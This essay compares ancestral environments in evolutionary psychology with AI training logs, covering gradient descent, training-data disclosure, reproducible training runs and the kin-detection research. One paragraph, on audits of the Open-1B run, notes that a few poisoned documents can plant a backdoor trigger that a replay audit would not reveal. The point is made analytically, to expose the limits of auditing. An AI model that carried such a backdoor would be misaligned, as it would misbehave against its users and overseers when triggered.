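# Ancestral environments as statistical composites, and what training logs show about what an AI model learned

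## What are the two things being compared, an ancestral environment and a training log?

In evolutionary biology, an ancestral environment is the set of past conditions under which natural selection gave a species a trait it has today. A training log is a developer's record of how a neural network learned from data. People study both kinds of history for much the same reason, to learn why an organism or a model responds to its surroundings as it does. But while a developer can save every document that goes into a model, nobody wrote down the conditions in which early humans lived.

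### Natural selection and adaptation

Natural selection happens when members of a population differ in ways their offspring can inherit, and some of those differences lead to more offspring than others. *Evolutionary Psychology*, a primer by the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby (1993), gives a hypothetical example. Some ancestral humans had neural circuits that made dung smell sweet, and others had circuits that made it repellent. Because dung carries contagious disease, the dung-eaters fell ill more often, had less time and energy for finding food and mates, and left fewer children. Since children's circuits tend to resemble their parents', each generation held fewer dung-eaters than the one before, until none remained. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment, such as the disease in the dung, that makes some heritable designs reproduce more than others.

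Whether a circuit spreads depends on its effect on offspring rather than lifespan, so one that leads mothers to risk death for their children can spread even though it shortens the mothers' lives. The right response to dung also depends on the species. A female dung fly does well to land on it and lay her eggs, because her larvae eat it. The same smell attracts dung flies and repels another species because dung affected their ancestors differently.

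An adaptation is a trait that organisms have today because it helped their ancestors reproduce. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* entry emphasizes that such a trait need not help them now. An appetite for fatty food may have served a nomadic band well and may do harm in a city full of fast food restaurants, but the harm today is not evidence that the appetite isn't an adaptation.

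A biologist who calls a trait an adaptation is making a claim about history and must support it with an account of past conditions. According to Cosmides and Tooby, the biologist must identify a problem that recurred during the species' evolution and whose solution affected reproduction, however indirectly. Driving a car meets neither condition, and people can do it as a by-product of circuits that evolved for other work. The evidence for claims of adaptation is often thin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is unclear what the past was like and even less clear what would have been adaptive in it. A better record of the past would address the first problem but might not help with the second.

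### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters or weights. Programmers choose the architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, and training sets the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs deviate from the right answers in the training data, and an algorithm changes the weights over and over so as to bring the loss down. Most such algorithms use gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, so each step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

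$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ the batch of examples at that step, $L$ the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Common training algorithms rescale the step in various ways but use the same basic idea.

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For example, the company Gensyn released a small model called Open-1B in September 2026. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that it has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, with about 4.7 million tokens per step for most of the run. On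 text kept out of training, the loss fell from 6.59 to 2.58, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 1 in 730 to about 1 in 13.

Developers call this first long stage pretraining. Fine-tuning continues with the same kind of step on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a program or a judge scores each attempt (an episode), and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all of these stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They next trained the models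 on long documents, fine-tuned them on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished most versions with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of a list of training data. The developer supplies the prompts, but the model writes the text used to update its weights, and that text depends on its weights at the time. A log of this stage would have to include the model's attempts and their scores. The stage is also an important part of training. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as the way it trains its models to reason.

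### Three levels of log

The least detailed training log is a list of documents. Even a list has to be read carefully, because a model isn't always trained on exactly what its developer collected. Ettinger and colleagues release both a pool of 9 trillion tokens of source text and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens they used for pretraining, and a mix can repeat parts of its pool. The Open-1B corpus holds 332 million documents totaling 450 billion tokens, but the run stopped at 400 billion, so about one token in nine never reached the model.

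A fuller log adds the order of the documents, the weight of each source in the mixture and the number of repetitions. For Open-1B, general web pages make up 66.7% of the mixture, educational web pages 13.3%, code 12.0% and scientific and mathematical text 8.0%, and no document appeared twice. Pseudorandom generators, which are deterministic procedures whose output looks random, set the order. One picked the source of each next document, and others shuffled the files within a source and the documents within a file. They all worked from a single starting number, or seed, of 42. Anyone with the seed, the corpus and the rules can therefore work out which text the model was trained on at step 50,000.

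The fullest log also includes the loss at each step, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run), the random seeds and the code. These records can correct the ordered list. Gensyn's code skips five updates whenever the gradient exceeds a set size, which happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. About 47 million tokens therefore went through the model without changing any weights, but a reader with only the ordered list would count them along with the rest.

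### Who publishes which level

The second and third levels come from open projects. Pythia, a family of research models, came with its data in training order and closely spaced checkpoints, as *Puro-2B* (2026) notes in a review of such work. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included tools for looking up which data the model was trained on at each step, and more than 500 checkpoints. Olmo 3 adds the data and code for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Open-1B has a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

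Many models that people call open have open weights but not open training data or code. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. The 14 with open data and code met 16.07 criteria on average, and the 27 with only open weights met 5.19. None of the 27 gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data. Part of that gap is true by definition, because the paper grouped releases by whether their data and code were available. The changes within model families are more informative, with disclosure falling in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rising in six. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and their sampling proportions, and the later reports have nothing equivalent.

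For closed models, an important public source is the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. Providers must use an official template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied since August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the timetable in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

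OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's text data in the top size band, more than 10 trillion tokens. It names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the sites OpenAI crawled by category, such as academic repositories, government resources and community sites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size band and also names Common Crawl. It mentions chats from users who allow their use, text from physical copies, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. Neither company lists individual documents, gives any source's share or describes the order of the training data, so neither summary reaches even the first level.

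The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, from Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 such summaries by late 2026, and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. It grades the GPT-6 Astra summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. But the form is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and the law calls for breadth rather than technical detail, so a provider could get top grades without giving researchers a training log. The companies presumably keep far fuller records in-house, but their own staff face the harder problem too.

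### Determining and showing

The fullest possible training log would contain the starting weights, the code and every batch in order. In principle, these determine the trained model, because each training step is a calculation with only one possible result.

In practice, rounding makes exact reproduction difficult. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Different chips add in different orders, so someone who follows an open recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights. Donaghy and colleagues removed the problem by forcing one order of addition and one stream of random numbers on all hardware. An auditor can now rerun any single step of Open-1B on an ordinary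 machine and compare the result, bit for bit, with a fingerprint that Gensyn published. The method made training about five times slower than standard software, but it establishes that a log with its code can determine a trained model.

Such a log can determine what the model learned without showing it to a reader, just as the number 8,633 determines its two prime factors without displaying them. A reader can find the factors by calculation, but carrying out the training calculation only produces the weights, which are what needed explaining.

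An audit makes the auditor certain which documents went into training, but Donaghy and colleagues go further than their method allows when they write that it makes the auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". For example, a handful of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If someone planted it with undisclosed data, the replay will not match the published fingerprints, which exposes the fraud. If those documents are in the published corpus among 332 million others, every step will match and the replayed model will have the same backdoor.

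Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a related point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that recognizes images, and students learn to read such code. The trained network has millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that this is because most of the information in the network comes from the world, much of which has no short description. For example, no one knows a short list of rules for playing the board game Go well, though three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe. They allow that researchers may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

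Stein and Raidl add that each training step starts from the weights left by all the earlier steps, and that small differences in the starting weights or the data can grow as training goes on. So a document has no fixed effect that a reader could look up, because its effect depended on the state of the model when it trained on that document. They call the resulting lack of understanding learning opacity, observe that it persists even for designers with full access, and think that some of its sources may be irreducible. That may well be right about the path of a billion weights, but most readers of a log are trying to learn something simpler. Someone who doesn't understand that path could still use well-chosen tests to find out that a model relies on one regularity (a pattern that holds across many training examples) and not on another.

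The losses are the closest thing in a third-level log to a record of learning, but each is an average over everything. A loss of 2.58 measures how well Open-1B predicts text, without showing how it does so. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study training as it unfolds. They regard predicting loss as routine by now, and predicting capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behavior as the challenge. Reading the documents can also mislead. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat "which data contributed?" and "how does the data shape computation?" as questions that need different evidence. They warn that a pattern a person can recognize in influential documents may not be what the model depends on.

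Biologists have to reconstruct the past of an adaptation from fragments. Tooby and Cosmides define that past, the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA), as a statistical composite in which each property of past environments is weighted by its frequency and its effect on reproduction. A complete training log can supply the exact frequencies. If it also supplies the equivalent of the effects, AI researchers can read from it which regularities a model came to use. If not, it only lists the material from which the model could have learned them, and researchers have to find the effects by measuring the model or running experiments that change its data.

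## What does it mean to call the ancestral environment a statistical composite?

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in *Attachment and Loss* (1969), a study of children's ties to the people who care for them. He described adaptedness as a relation between a structure, an outcome, and an environment in which the structure attains that outcome. His example was a small car that suits London streets. Its performance there doesn't show whether it would also suit the Sahara. Engineers choose the environment they design a car for, but nobody chose one for the human heart or for a child's fear of being left alone. For living things, the environment of adaptedness is the one in which the structure evolved.

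Bowlby applied the idea to single systems as well as to whole species. A cat's heart and blood vessels work within certain ranges of oxygen, pressure and temperature, and the systems behind maternal care have their own ranges. For humans, however, he defined the relevant environment by period, as the one people inhabited for two million years until the changes of the last few thousand. He estimated that people have lived in modified environments for no more than 0.5% of that time.

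He also redefined the outcome, from the survival of the population in the first edition to the survival of an individual's genes in the second, because biologists had by then discredited the older view. The change matters because comparing the importance of two past conditions requires a common unit.

### The 1990 definition

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) turned Bowlby's phrase into a statistical concept. They argued against researchers who explained behavior by showing that it raises the number of offspring today. An organism gets its genes at conception, so present selection can only shape later generations. If a behavior helps people reproduce now, and not just by luck, then past selection produced the mechanisms behind it and present conditions still resemble past ones in the ways that matter. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) also argued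 against such researchers. He examined two studies of whether present behavior is adaptive and concluded that they neither tested nor inspired new hypotheses about the design of the mind.

A biologist who explains a trait by its evolutionary past has to specify which past. Tooby and Cosmides define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as "a statistical composite of the adaptation-relevant properties of the ancestral environments" that a population encountered, with the properties "weighted by their frequency and fitness-consequences". They reject defining it as a place, a habitat or a period.

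The word "relevant" restricts the composite to properties that interacted with the organism's existing design. For an animal in a meadow, the brightness and color of daylight are relevant to its eyes, and the chemistry of the plants is relevant to its gut. The relevant properties differ for each organ, and they also change as the species evolves. The outline of a distant predator is irrelevant to a species that can only distinguish day from night, but it becomes relevant once some members of the population can form images.

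### Frequency times effect

Tooby and Cosmides give no formula for the weights. The simplest reading multiplies how often a condition occurred by how much difference it made to reproduction:

$$\text{weight of condition } i = \frac{p_i\,|s_i|}{\sum_j p_j\,|s_j|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the time that condition $i$ held. The effect $s_i$ is the percentage by which carriers of a design out-reproduced carriers of the alternative under that condition, and it is negative if they reproduced less. The vertical bars drop the sign, so harm counts as much as benefit.

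Suppose some members of an annual plant species inherit shallow roots and the rest inherit deep ones. In ordinary seasons the shallow-rooted plants leave 0.1% more offspring, because they use fewer resources to grow roots. In droughts they leave 10% fewer.

| Season | Share of seasons | Effect of shallow roots | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | +0.1% | +0.095% | 16% |
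| Drought | 5% | −10% | −0.5% | 84% |

Droughts come in only one season in twenty but carry about 84% of the weight. The products add up to an average loss of 0.405% a season, so shallow roots slowly disappear. Because numbers multiply from one season to the next, the true rate of loss is slightly higher, about 0.43%. A population that began with equal numbers of the two kinds would have about 65 shallow-rooted plants for every 100 deep-rooted ones after a hundred seasons. Shallow roots do better in 95 of those seasons, so someone with only a list of the seasons would probably have predicted that they would spread. They would break even only if droughts came in about one season in a hundred.

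The effects in this sum are differences between designs, so a fire that kills half of the plants, whatever their roots, has no weight. The phrase "fitness-consequences" leaves this somewhat unclear, but Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as a set of characteristics that spread its own genetic basis better than the alternatives then in the population, and an event that affects every alternative equally can't favor any of them. The weights therefore depend on which designs are competing. If the rival design also withered in dry soil, shallow roots would lose little in a drought, and droughts would count for less even if the weather were the same.

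### One adaptation and one stretch of change

Each composite is specific to one adaptation and one period of its evolution. It covers the environments a population encountered while a design feature changed from one state to another. For the human language faculty, that period runs from the faculty's first traces to its present form, though Tooby and Cosmides add that a real analysis might have to divide it into steps. Once a design has settled, selection may maintain it by removing departures from it, which biologists call stabilizing selection. Tooby and Cosmides also count this later period as a primary part of the EEA.

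For everyday purposes they relax the rule and let a biologist speak of the EEA of a whole species, meaning the composite for the most recent period in which its present set of adaptations took shape. They had used "Pleistocene", the epoch that ended about 10,000 years ago, in this sense for humans, allowing for a few minor exceptions such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

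### Invariances

Tooby and Cosmides break each composite down into statistical regularities that affected reproduction and lasted long enough to change the design. They call these regularities invariances, a slightly misleading name because the conditions may vary a great deal as long as the pattern of variation stays the same.

A very simple invariance would be that the temperature never fell below freezing. This constant still affects how designs compare, even though every design met it, because it determines which ones waste effort. A mutant that makes antifreeze spends resources on it every season and gains nothing, so selection removes it. Another of their examples is a temperature with a mean of 31.2 °C and a standard deviation of 8.1. The spread matters as well as the mean. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, about one in twenty falls outside the range from 15 to 47 degrees, and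 an animal built for a steady 31 would often be in trouble.

Their most elaborate example is about kangaroo rats, small desert rodents hunted by birds called shrikes. Predation is 17.6% more likely under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but this holds for the first 60 days after the winter solstice and for rats that range as adult males do. The last condition is about the rat itself, and rats with different habits in the same desert may face a different pattern of risk. An invariance therefore describes how the surroundings affect a given design, so it can't be found by measuring the surroundings alone.

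A composite made of conditional statistics describes droughts and ordinary seasons separately, so selection can act on the difference between them. A simple average would instead describe an environment that never existed. The average of nineteen ordinary seasons and one drought is a slightly dry season, and a plant suited to it might do badly in all twenty. A plant that grew shallow roots in ordinary seasons and deep ones in droughts would keep the 0.1% gain and avoid the 10% loss, provided that some early sign distinguished the two and that the flexibility itself reduced the plant's fitness only slightly.

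Many adaptations are conditional in this way. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* typically begins life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. Individual fish differ, but Tooby and Cosmides locate the adaptation in the rule for changing sex and the organs of each sex, which all the fish share.

### From properties to selection pressures

The definition changed in later work. In *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2005), a handbook chapter, Tooby and Cosmides describe the ancestral environment as a composite of lasting selection pressures, or cause-and-effect relationships. These pressures raised the frequency of the alleles (gene variants) behind an adaptation until nearly the whole species had them or they settled at a stable share of the population. Tooby and Cosmides use almost the same sentence in *The Theoretical Foundations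 of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015).

A visitor could measure a property such as dry soil with no plants around, but a selection pressure exists only where the property affects which plants reproduce. The later definition can therefore leave out the weights, because the idea of a pressure that moves alleles already includes both frequency and effect. This makes the definition shorter but probably also easier to misuse. The 1990 wording makes clear that a biologist has two quantities to find, whereas a reader of the later wording could mistake a list of common hardships for a list of selection pressures.

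The later wording also seems to narrow the period. It describes the pressures that raised the alleles to their present frequency but does not mention the stabilizing selection that kept them there. The 1990 version is better on this point. Fish in dark caves tend to lose their eyes over many generations, which suggests that eyes last only while there is light to make them useful.

The 2015 chapter explains that the pressures have to be enduring because temporary conditions can't push gene frequencies in one direction long enough to build a complex design. The droughts in the example count as enduring because they return at a steady rate, even though each one is brief. A single catastrophe might kill far more plants and still contribute little to the structure of their roots. Tooby and Cosmides describe the composite as the specific part of the past that caused the adaptation.

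That part reaches much further back for some adaptations than for others. The light conditions that shaped the vertebrate eye have stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, and anyone can still observe them by turning off artificial lights. The social conditions that led human fathers to provide for their children are almost certainly less than two million years old.

### Organisms as records of the past

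If selection adds up past conditions in this way, the resulting design is evidence about them. Tooby and Cosmides call species "data recording instruments", whose designs have registered, weighted and summed enormous numbers of encounters with past environments. Eyes are evidence of light, and immune systems of disease that affected reproduction. They infer from male sexual jealousy that female infidelity was part of the EEA of both humans and ring doves. They would use the same method to choose between competing accounts of the past. If humans turned out to have mental specializations for hunting but none for scavenging, that would indicate that hunting mattered more in recent human evolution.

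They think this evidence is much better than measurements of selection in living populations, which sample one moment out of four billion years. They compare such measurements to studying today's wind to explain the Grand Canyon's sediments. The wind may account for the top 0.02 millimeters but mislead researchers about the other 3,000 meters.

But the summing limits what biologists can recover. In the root example, selection against shallow roots depends on the frequency of droughts multiplied by the loss in each one, which comes to 0.5%. Droughts in 5% of seasons with a loss of 10% would give that product, and so would droughts in half of all seasons with a loss of 1%. From deep roots alone, biologists can infer that droughts mattered, but not whether they were rare and severe or common and mild. They can infer more from a more intricate design. If kangaroo rats were especially cautious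 on clear moonlit nights in winter, for example, that would be hard to explain unless some danger followed the same pattern. For this reason, Tooby and Cosmides base their claim on complex adaptations, and treat an improbably close fit between a design and a problem as a statistical test of whether the problem existed.

Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that the method can look circular, because biologists would be using adaptations to discover the past and then using the past to discover adaptations. They answer that studying many adaptations together removes the circularity, much as algebra can solve for several unknowns if there are enough equations. Suppose a second trait of the plant shows that its average loss from droughts was 0.2% a season, and experiments show that a single drought causes a 4% loss. Then droughts came in 5% of seasons, and the loss from shallow roots in a drought must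 have been 10%.

The comparison with algebra also shows when the answer would fail. Equations help only if they are independent, and two inferences that assume the same story about ancestral mating count as only one. Each adaptation also has its own EEA, so studying another one adds unknowns as well as evidence, and it helps only if the adaptations reflect some of the same conditions. There is some overlap for infidelity. Besides jealousy, they cite bodily adaptations to sperm competition, in which the sperm of different males compete inside one female, and this evidence doesn't depend on any theory of the emotions. Their answer is therefore reasonable for conditions that affected many traits, but much weaker for a pressure that shaped only one.

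### Variation and the weight of recent time

The anthropologist Paul Turke complained in 1990 that the concept depicts the human past as a "featureless monolith" that began to change only with agriculture. Tooby and Cosmides replied that a composite is uniform only in the sense that it is a single description, which can cover any amount of variation. Their kangaroo rat example supports this, so Turke's complaint fails as an objection to the definition.

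The objection has more force against the way people used the concept. Laland (2002), in *Sense and Nonsense*, reports that researchers generally took the EEA to be the Pleistocene environment of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Tooby and Cosmides encouraged this reading. In *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, they explain the EEA as the challenges hunter-gatherers faced and the circumstances in which they faced them, but in the next sentence they deny that it is a particular place or time.

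Turke also asked why the last 500 human generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides answered that they matter no less, but that they should be compared with the last 50,000, which are 100 times more important. This answer counts generations but ignores the strength of selection, which is the other half of their definition. In the root example, ordinary seasons outnumber droughts by 19 to one but carry about a fifth as much weight. If selection had been unusually strong in the last 500 generations, they would carry much more weight than their share of the 50,000.

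In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique* (2006), the philosopher David Buller makes a similar point, following the biologist David Sloan Wilson. He argues that biologists should ask how much evolution can happen in a given number of generations, not what share of its history a species spent in some environment. In one experiment, researchers moved guppies from places with many predators to places with few. Within 18 generations, the guppies evolved to mature later and to have fewer, larger offspring in each litter. By comparison, about 400 human generations have passed since the Pleistocene.

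Tooby and Cosmides can reply that a complex adaptation needs many genes to spread through the population, which takes a long time however strong the selection is. Their estimate of that time fell from thousands of generations in *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* to hundreds in their chapter ten years later. Buller grants that 400 generations could not build a human mind from scratch, but he thinks they were enough to modify one. The 1990 definition is compatible with both claims because it ties each composite to a particular change, so the composite for building a complex adaptation may be very old even if the one for its latest adjustment is quite recent.

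### The grain problem

Tying each composite to one adaptation also makes it necessary to decide what counts as one adaptation, which is difficult. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths called this the grain problem in 1999, and Atkinson and Wheeler examine it in detail in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* (2003). Choosing a mate might be a single adaptive problem or several, such as finding someone with good reproductive prospects and finding someone who would make a good parent. Good reproductive prospects can be divided further into youth, health and status. If no level of description has priority over the others, the choice of one is often arbitrary. Sterelny and Griffiths suspect that people regard mate choice as one problem only because they already assume that a single mental device deals with it.

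The weights depend on how finely we divide the conditions. Suppose that half of the droughts come early in the season and reduce the fitness of shallow-rooted plants by 18%, while the other half come late and reduce it by 2%. Multiplying each reduction by how often that kind of drought occurs gives 0.45% and 0.05%. The total is still 0.5%, so shallow roots disappear at the same rate as before. But the explanation for their disappearance changes, because early droughts now carry about 76% of the total weight and late ones only 8%, though both are equally common.

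Atkinson and Wheeler distinguish two arguments that Sterelny and Griffiths might be making. One depends on what Atkinson and Wheeler call an independence criterion, which requires biologists to be able to specify the adaptive problem without mentioning the trait it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the explanation already contains the thing to be explained. If Darwinian explanations must meet this criterion, biologists cannot identify the trait first, and the objection is decisive.

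The other argument does not require the criterion. Biologists may then use a known mental device to determine the grain of the problem, and the objection succeeds only if no such devices exist. Sterelny and Griffiths give reasons to doubt that they do. In social life, one individual's solution creates a problem for others. Better cheating selects for better detection of cheating, which selects for still better cheating, so the problem may change too quickly for selection to produce a specialized device to solve it.

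Atkinson and Wheeler think the second argument is stronger. They point out that Sterelny and Griffiths describe adaptation as a process that transforms the environment, which leaves little room for problems that exist before adaptation. Yet Sterelny and Griffiths, they note, still consider this account Darwinian. The 1990 definition couldn't meet the independence criterion anyway, because it includes properties according to their relevance to a given adaptation.

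Even so, Atkinson and Wheeler doubt that finding the device first would solve the problem, because devices can be divided up too. The biologist Richard Lewontin asked in 1978 whether the unit of evolution is the leg, the foot or a single toe. Parts of the brain raise the same question. When Atkinson and Wheeler wrote, researchers disagreed about whether the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, deals with social threats, with danger in general, or with distress or ambiguity, and each answer would give it a different EEA.

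In Buller's example, a girl might learn to choose good peaches by imitating her parents, and later learn to choose a mate by imitating other women. Finding food and finding a mate look like two problems, but a single capacity for social learning would handle both, so its composite would have to cover both. If human minds often work that way, we can't count adaptations by listing the problems that ancestors faced.

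Atkinson and Wheeler conclude that evolutionary psychologists can work despite the grain problem. Researchers reason from problems to the devices that might solve them and from known devices back to the problems, and each kind of inference can correct the other. Symons places adaptationist hypotheses on a continuum from general to specific, which suggests that coarse and fine descriptions can be compatible. For example, it can be true both that droughts removed shallow roots and that early droughts removed most of them.

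The finer description is worth having when some available design would do better in one kind of drought than in the other, because selection can then act on the difference. The right grain therefore depends on facts about the designs, which makes it less arbitrary than Sterelny and Griffiths suggest, but also means that nobody can derive the composite from a description of the environment alone. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* raises the further difficulty that the proposed solutions seem to require detailed information about the EEA. Researchers would need to know a good deal about the composite before they could settle how to describe it.

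### Adaptively relevant environments

In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed replacing the EEA with "adaptively relevant environments". An adaptation's relevant environment consists of the features of the surroundings it must interact with to give a reproductive advantage. Whether modern people live in an unnatural environment then becomes a separate question for each adaptation. Cofnas (2016) cites Irons in connection with the term "evolutionarily novel", which describes features of the present environment that differ from the ancestral one. A lit city street at midnight is novel for whatever adaptations time human sleep by the sun, but not for the organs of balance, because gravity hasn't changed.

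Much of this was already in the 1990 definition, and some of it in Bowlby's remarks about single systems. Irons's term helps mainly because its plural discourages readers from picturing one ancestral savannah. A 2024 tutorial on evolutionary mismatch from ProSocial World takes a similar approach and defines ancestral and novel environments relative to a named trait, its selection pressures and its effects on fitness. Irons's term doesn't provide the weights, however. A biologist who knows that rainfall is relevant to roots still has to find out how often droughts came and how much each kind of root lost in them.

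## Would a complete record of the past show which cues an adaptation uses?

Suppose biologists had a record of every encounter that any ancestor of a species ever had. AI developers can come close to such a record for a neural network. For an animal, it would show how often each condition held and how the individuals who met it fared, but it might not show what the animal responds to. Animals can't detect poison or kinship directly, so they rely on cues, which are detectable properties that accompanied what mattered, such as a bitter taste. Most past encounters offered several possible cues at once.

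### Growing up together as a cue of kinship

The children of close relatives are more likely than others to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. He thought the aversion evolved because it prevented inbreeding. But in his account it depends on growing up together, so it should also arise between unrelated children who share a home.

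Tooby and Cosmides use this idea to show how a biologist should explain present behavior. They start with the harm from inbreeding, then ask how many harmful variants people in ancestral bands carried, how likely incest was in such groups, and which signs of kinship were available and reliable. They propose a mechanism only after asking these questions. It estimates kinship from how long two children were in close contact during their first several years.

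Their test case is the kibbutz, a type of collective community in Israel. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim raised children in same-age groups that slept in a children's house and spent a few hours each afternoon with their parents. As adults, these children reportedly had little sexual interest in one another, though they were unrelated. Tooby and Cosmides call the shared nursery an environmental "mutation" because it changed a condition that the mechanism depended on. A researcher who assumed that behavior serves reproduction today might look for a hidden benefit of avoiding nursery mates, such as strangers being easier to deceive. In their view, the avoidance needs no present benefit, because the mechanism responds to a cue that used to indicate kinship.

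The ancestral record would contain few cases like the kibbutz. It would show that children who grew up together were mostly relatives, and that siblings also shared a mother, watched her nurse the younger ones, ate the same food and looked alike. A mechanism that used any one of these cues would have prevented most mating between siblings.

### The kin-detection study

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) surveyed more than 600 people about their siblings for *The architecture of human kin detection*, to find out which cues people use to recognize siblings. They could not ethically change how people were raised, so they relied on existing differences between families. They expected two cues to matter. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which in ancestral conditions was excellent evidence that the baby was a sibling. A younger child can't have seen their mother caring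 for an older sibling as a newborn, and would have to rely on how long the two lived together while growing up.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that evolution must have specified these cues in advance, because a child could not learn which cues best predict kinship without already knowing who the kin were.

Participants reported how many favors they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney, and these answers made up an altruism score. Some participants ranked 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. Others reported their disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together before the participant turned 18, with the number of cases in parentheses.

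| Measure | Mother's care not seen | Mother's care seen |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 (185) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

A correlation of 0.41 means that time together accounts for about 17% of the variation in altruism. Time together predicted altruism moderately among people without the maternal cue and hardly at all among people with it. The same pattern appears for helping and sexual aversion, which suggests that a single internal estimate of kinship affects both. For moral opposition, however, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance in one of the study's two tests.

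Older siblings can have both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues compared them directly in 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling. The maternal cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, and still at 0.22 after they controlled for time together. Time together correlated with altruism at 0.24, which fell to 0.04 after they controlled for the maternal cue.

This comparison is less secure than it looks because only about 26 of the 128 pairs lacked the maternal cue, and the two cues were correlated at 0.66. The survey counted the maternal cue as present if the older sibling had lived with the younger one from birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. It didn't measure whether anyone had watched their mother nurse a baby. The two conditions together predicted altruism better than either did alone, but families that meet both probably differ from others in many ways, including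 what the parents tell the older child about the baby.

The study addresses some of the alternatives. If time together were only a sign of a stable or traditional family, time spent with a same-sex sibling should also have predicted moral opposition to incest, but the correlation was −0.01. Time together also predicted participants' altruism and aversion toward siblings they believed were adopted or step-siblings. *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) had found that time together predicted opposition to incest even among people who were genetically unrelated, which counts against a mechanism that works only by comparing others' smell or appearance with one's own. Even so, the 2007 paper says the real cues may be unidentified ones that are very highly correlated with the two it measured.

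In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides thought the cue was close contact in the first several years of life. By 2007 they favored the total time together up to adulthood, with the mother's care of a newborn as a better cue when it was available. They changed their minds because of questionnaires answered by living people, not because of a discovery about ancestral families.

### The kibbutz evidence reconsidered

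The best-known kibbutz data come from the anthropologist Joseph Shepher, who examined 2,769 marriages in the 1970s. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shor and Simchai object in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009) that marriages are a poor measure of attraction, because most people raised on a kibbutz went into the army after school and met other partners there. Shepher had also claimed that parents welcomed marriages within the group, but his evidence was one parent's joke, and several earlier researchers had described strong disapproval of sex between peers.

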